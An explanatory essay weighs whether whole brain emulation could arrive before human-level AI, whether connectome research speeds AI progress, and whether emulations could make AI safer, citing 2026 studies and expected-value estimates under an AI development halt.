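A long halt in AI development is the clearest way for emulation to come first. The halt would have to last more than 20 years on Schons's optimistic dates, and 40 to 70 years with his longer delays. Its rules would also have to allow the machine learning that brain mapping depends on to trace neurons. An emulation would need a computing cluster large enough to run more than a thousand copies of a large AI model, so a halt that restricted such clusters could stop emulation too.

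Machine learning might instead stall on its own. AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but remain unreliable at work that takes months to judge. Such an AI could still help trace neurons and fit brain models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a stall in the 2030s remains possible. For a human emulation to arrive first, the stall would have to last long enough for researchers to finish the laboratory work that AI could not speed up.

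The brain might also be simpler to model than most neuroscientists expect. Perhaps a wiring diagram and a few molecular labels are enough to predict how each neuron behaves, and a few learning rules apply throughout the brain. Researchers could then skip much of the recording and many of the experiments on synapses. They would still have to map a mouse brain, which Schons thinks would take about five years, and then build thousands of new microscopes to scan a human one. Emulation would therefore be unlikely to come first if human-level AI arrives by the early 2030s.

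## Does brain mapping matter to AI if emulation comes second?

Brain mapping has done little for AI so far, and emulations would probably arrive too late to make the first human-level AI safer. The main exception would be if the world halted AI development long enough to build emulations first.

### Could partial results speed up AI?

In 2014 Bostrom expected work on emulation to lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, a post on LessWrong, argues against the research on these grounds. An emulation needs accurate models of many kinds of cells, circuits and slow chemical changes, and some of these are much harder to study than others. Researchers would therefore learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence well before they could copy a whole brain, and AI companies could use that knowledge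 in the meantime. On this view, a project does harm until it succeeds, and most projects would stall before then.

The post rejects two ways around the problem. A project could keep its findings secret, but that would be hard over many years. It could also try to copy the brain without learning how it works, but every practical plan saves effort by modelling parts of the brain, and AI companies could use those models.

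Neuroscience has not helped AI much lately. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, classifies the main advances in deep learning by how much they owed to brain research. It counts two as strongly influenced, the original idea of a neural network and the 1989 convolutional network, which processes images. It finds no meaningful input from neuroscience in any advance it lists from 2015 onwards, including the transformer. Even the early ideas owed little to accurate biology. The historian Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), calls the simplified neuron that the field began with "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems.

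The memo guesses that neuroscience now supplies about 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Spending that much on emulation would then bring AI forward by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The range is 0.2 to 4 days. The upper end is high enough to allow for a 20 percent chance per decade that brain research supplies a missing idea that makes AI arrive five years earlier.

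This is a rough calculation, made with help from an AI model, and it assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as the average dollar spent on neuroscience. Emulation research might help more, because it aims directly at the mechanisms behind intelligence. A small grant would hardly matter, but by the same formula, a $30 billion programme, within the range Schons expects for a first human emulation, would bring AI forward by almost eight months. If human-level AI arrives within a few years, though, there won't be time to spend that much.

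### Would a map reveal how the brain learns?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, mostly agrees with the case against full emulation projects but thinks brain maps are different. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and AI developers would want to copy that algorithm. A connectome mostly records what the algorithm has produced, just as the parameters of a trained neural network reflect what it learned but do not include the program that trained it.

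In the comments on the post, Byrnes adds that language models already apply existing knowledge very well, so decoding what an animal knows would not help AI developers much. He also doubts that a larger map would add much to the thousands of small studies of cortical circuits that laboratories have already published.

Byrnes expects maps to be more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, for the social instincts behind compassion. These regions have a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and by his estimate researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first. The results might help developers choose rewards that train AI to care about people. Developers don't need this knowledge to make AI more capable, so Byrnes thinks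 publishing it would do little to speed up AI development.

The post's author replies that such research is probably safe, but for the same reason unlikely to solve the hardest problems, such as whether an AI that can modify itself will keep its goals. The author also distrusts promises of a large gain in safety for a small gain in capability, because earlier ones turned out badly. But the author concedes that the case against emulation research is not mainly about connectomics by itself.

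The connectome-based model of learning in the elephantnose fish is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's view, though the fish's hindbrain circuit is far more specialised than the cortex. A bigger uncertainty is whether future AI will learn as animals do. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they transform the world. If they don't, he thinks human-level AI will arrive too soon for other research programmes to matter. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes such an early arrival more likely.

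### Have any AI systems gained from a connectome?

The clearest gain comes from Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They built an artificial network with the wiring of the male fly, about 166,700 units and 25.6 million connections, and trained the strength of each connection. For comparison, they randomly rewired the network but kept the same number of connections into and out of each unit.

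| Task | Fly wiring | Random rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers with a sum of at most 100 | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Matching descriptions to the order of two simulated sensations (chance is 16.7%) | 61.6% | 44.2% |

The fly's wiring helped, but it is unclear which feature of the wiring was responsible. About 30 percent of its connections are matched by one running the other way between the same two neurons, compared with about 0.5 percent after rewiring. A designer might therefore get the same benefit by adding two-way links, without a connectome. The tasks were also tiny, and even with more than 25 million adjustable connection strengths, the network got about one sum in 14 wrong.

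Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of moving edges. After five training steps, its error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. But both versions had started with settings learned on the real wiring, and the random wiring had changed how many connections each neuron had. When Dhiman fixed both problems, the errors were 0.516 and 0.517. Dhiman compared the versions only after five and ten steps, so a difference could still appear later. Cho and colleagues avoided the same two problems, which makes their result more convincing.

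The outcome can also depend on properties that a wiring map leaves out. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) tested a model of the mushroom body, the part of the fly brain that learns about smells. The real wiring from its main neurons to its output neurons did 9 percentage points better than a shuffled version when Liu tuned each wiring separately, but 9 points worse when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies. Other advantages held in every test. For example, keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning.

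Other researchers have borrowed the fly's general layout instead of its exact wiring. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyVision, a network with 3.7 million parameters that correctly classified 66.5 percent of photographs in a standard test. ResNet18, a conventional design from 2015, scored 69.3 percent with 11.7 million. Having fewer parameters saved memory, but a FlyVision model of nearly the same size and accuracy needed about four times as many operations per image as ResNet18.

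A connectome can also be usable without being better than an ordinary design. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) shows that a network built on the unaltered wiring of a fly larva can recognise images and solve chess puzzles. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that the adult fly's wiring does best among networks with similarly economical wiring. This advantage may not carry over to AI, because brains have to limit the length of their fibres and software doesn't.

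None of these networks comes close to the leading AI models, but investors are betting that brain research will produce something better. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that plans to build a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study small units of cortex. Flourish wants AI that uses much less power and can learn continuously, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Because Flourish has five times the budget the memo considered and aims directly at AI, the memo's estimate of about one day is a poor guide to what the company might achieve.

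### Could emulations make AI safer?

The safety argument starts from Bostrom's point that an emulation might inherit human values. A faithful copy of a kind, sensible person would also start with ordinary human abilities, and many copies could work on AI safety or supervise other AI systems. Governments could allow emulations while banning other advanced AI. Researchers could also study human values in action by pausing, inspecting and rerunning an emulation.

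*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations would arrive too late to affect the most important decisions about AI. Hiring more living experts would also be far cheaper than running emulations.

Fidelity is a deeper problem. Slightly wrong learning rules could alter a person much as drugs do, and the memo warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". Byrnes warns that if researchers understood the cortex before they understood innate drives, they might build an emulation as clever as the original person but without the instincts that made that person safe. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the model could have a similar effect. The net-harm post describes an emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds, then drifts as its artificial learning rules take over. Even a perfect copy might become less trustworthy in the strange circumstances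 of being an emulation.

The memo is less convincing about human values. It argues that an emulation would add little, because language models have already learned much about values from human writing and researchers can interview living people. But knowing what people value doesn't make an AI act on it, and an emulation might help by providing a working example of a mind that does. A better objection is that research on the brain's reward circuits could yield useful lessons long before anyone completed an emulation. Byrnes hopes to get such early lessons from connectomics.

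### What if the world halted AI development?

Emulations could matter if governments halted AI development as too dangerous and the halt lasted until emulations were ready. The memo assumes that existing AI could still help with the research, so building an emulation would take 12 months. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would bring it forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days, because working out how neurons and synapses change would need near-human-level AI anyway.

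Those nine days matter only if the halt would have collapsed during them. If the chance of collapse is h each month, the added chance that emulations arrive in time is approximately

0.3 × h × e^(−12h).

The average length of the halt is 1/h months, which gives these results:

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Added chance from the $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
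| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The money helps most when the halt lasts, on average, about as long as emulation takes to build. Shorter halts usually end too early for nine days to make a difference, and longer ones usually give researchers enough time to finish without the extra money.

Since nobody knows how long a halt would last, the memo settles on 0.3 percent. It puts the chance that the world agrees on a halt and that emulations prove useful at 1 percent. It also assumes that getting them in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The $100 million would therefore reduce the overall risk by

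0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003,

or three in a million.

All of these inputs are guesses, and the nine days may be too pessimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues want to start now, using small animals to learn how structure determines function. Byrnes also favours starting slow research such as connectomics early, because even very intelligent researchers would need time and experimental data. If early work saved three months instead of nine days, the benefit would be about ten times as large.

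The 12-month estimate matters even more. If governments halted AI before it could do much of the research, a human emulation would be about 22 years away on Schons's optimistic dates. If such halts lasted ten years on average, the chance of one lasting 22 years would be only about 11 percent.

### Reasons other than AI safety

Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought transferring thought and behaviour from human brains into AI models might give the models human values. By 2026 he was less certain, because AI was developing so quickly.

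He now sees potentially greater value in science and medicine. Researchers could try some experiments on a model before running them on living subjects, for example in mental health research. They could also test ideas about how neural firing relates to personality and consciousness. Google Research gives similar reasons for mapping brains, including the hope of one day repairing damaged neural pathways.

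Emulation could be useful in these ways even if human-level AI arrives first, although AI might make the same discoveries by other routes. Schons also hopes that brain models will reveal computational solutions that evolved in brains, so that people can use them elsewhere. AI is an obvious place to use them, which is the spillover that critics of emulation research fear.
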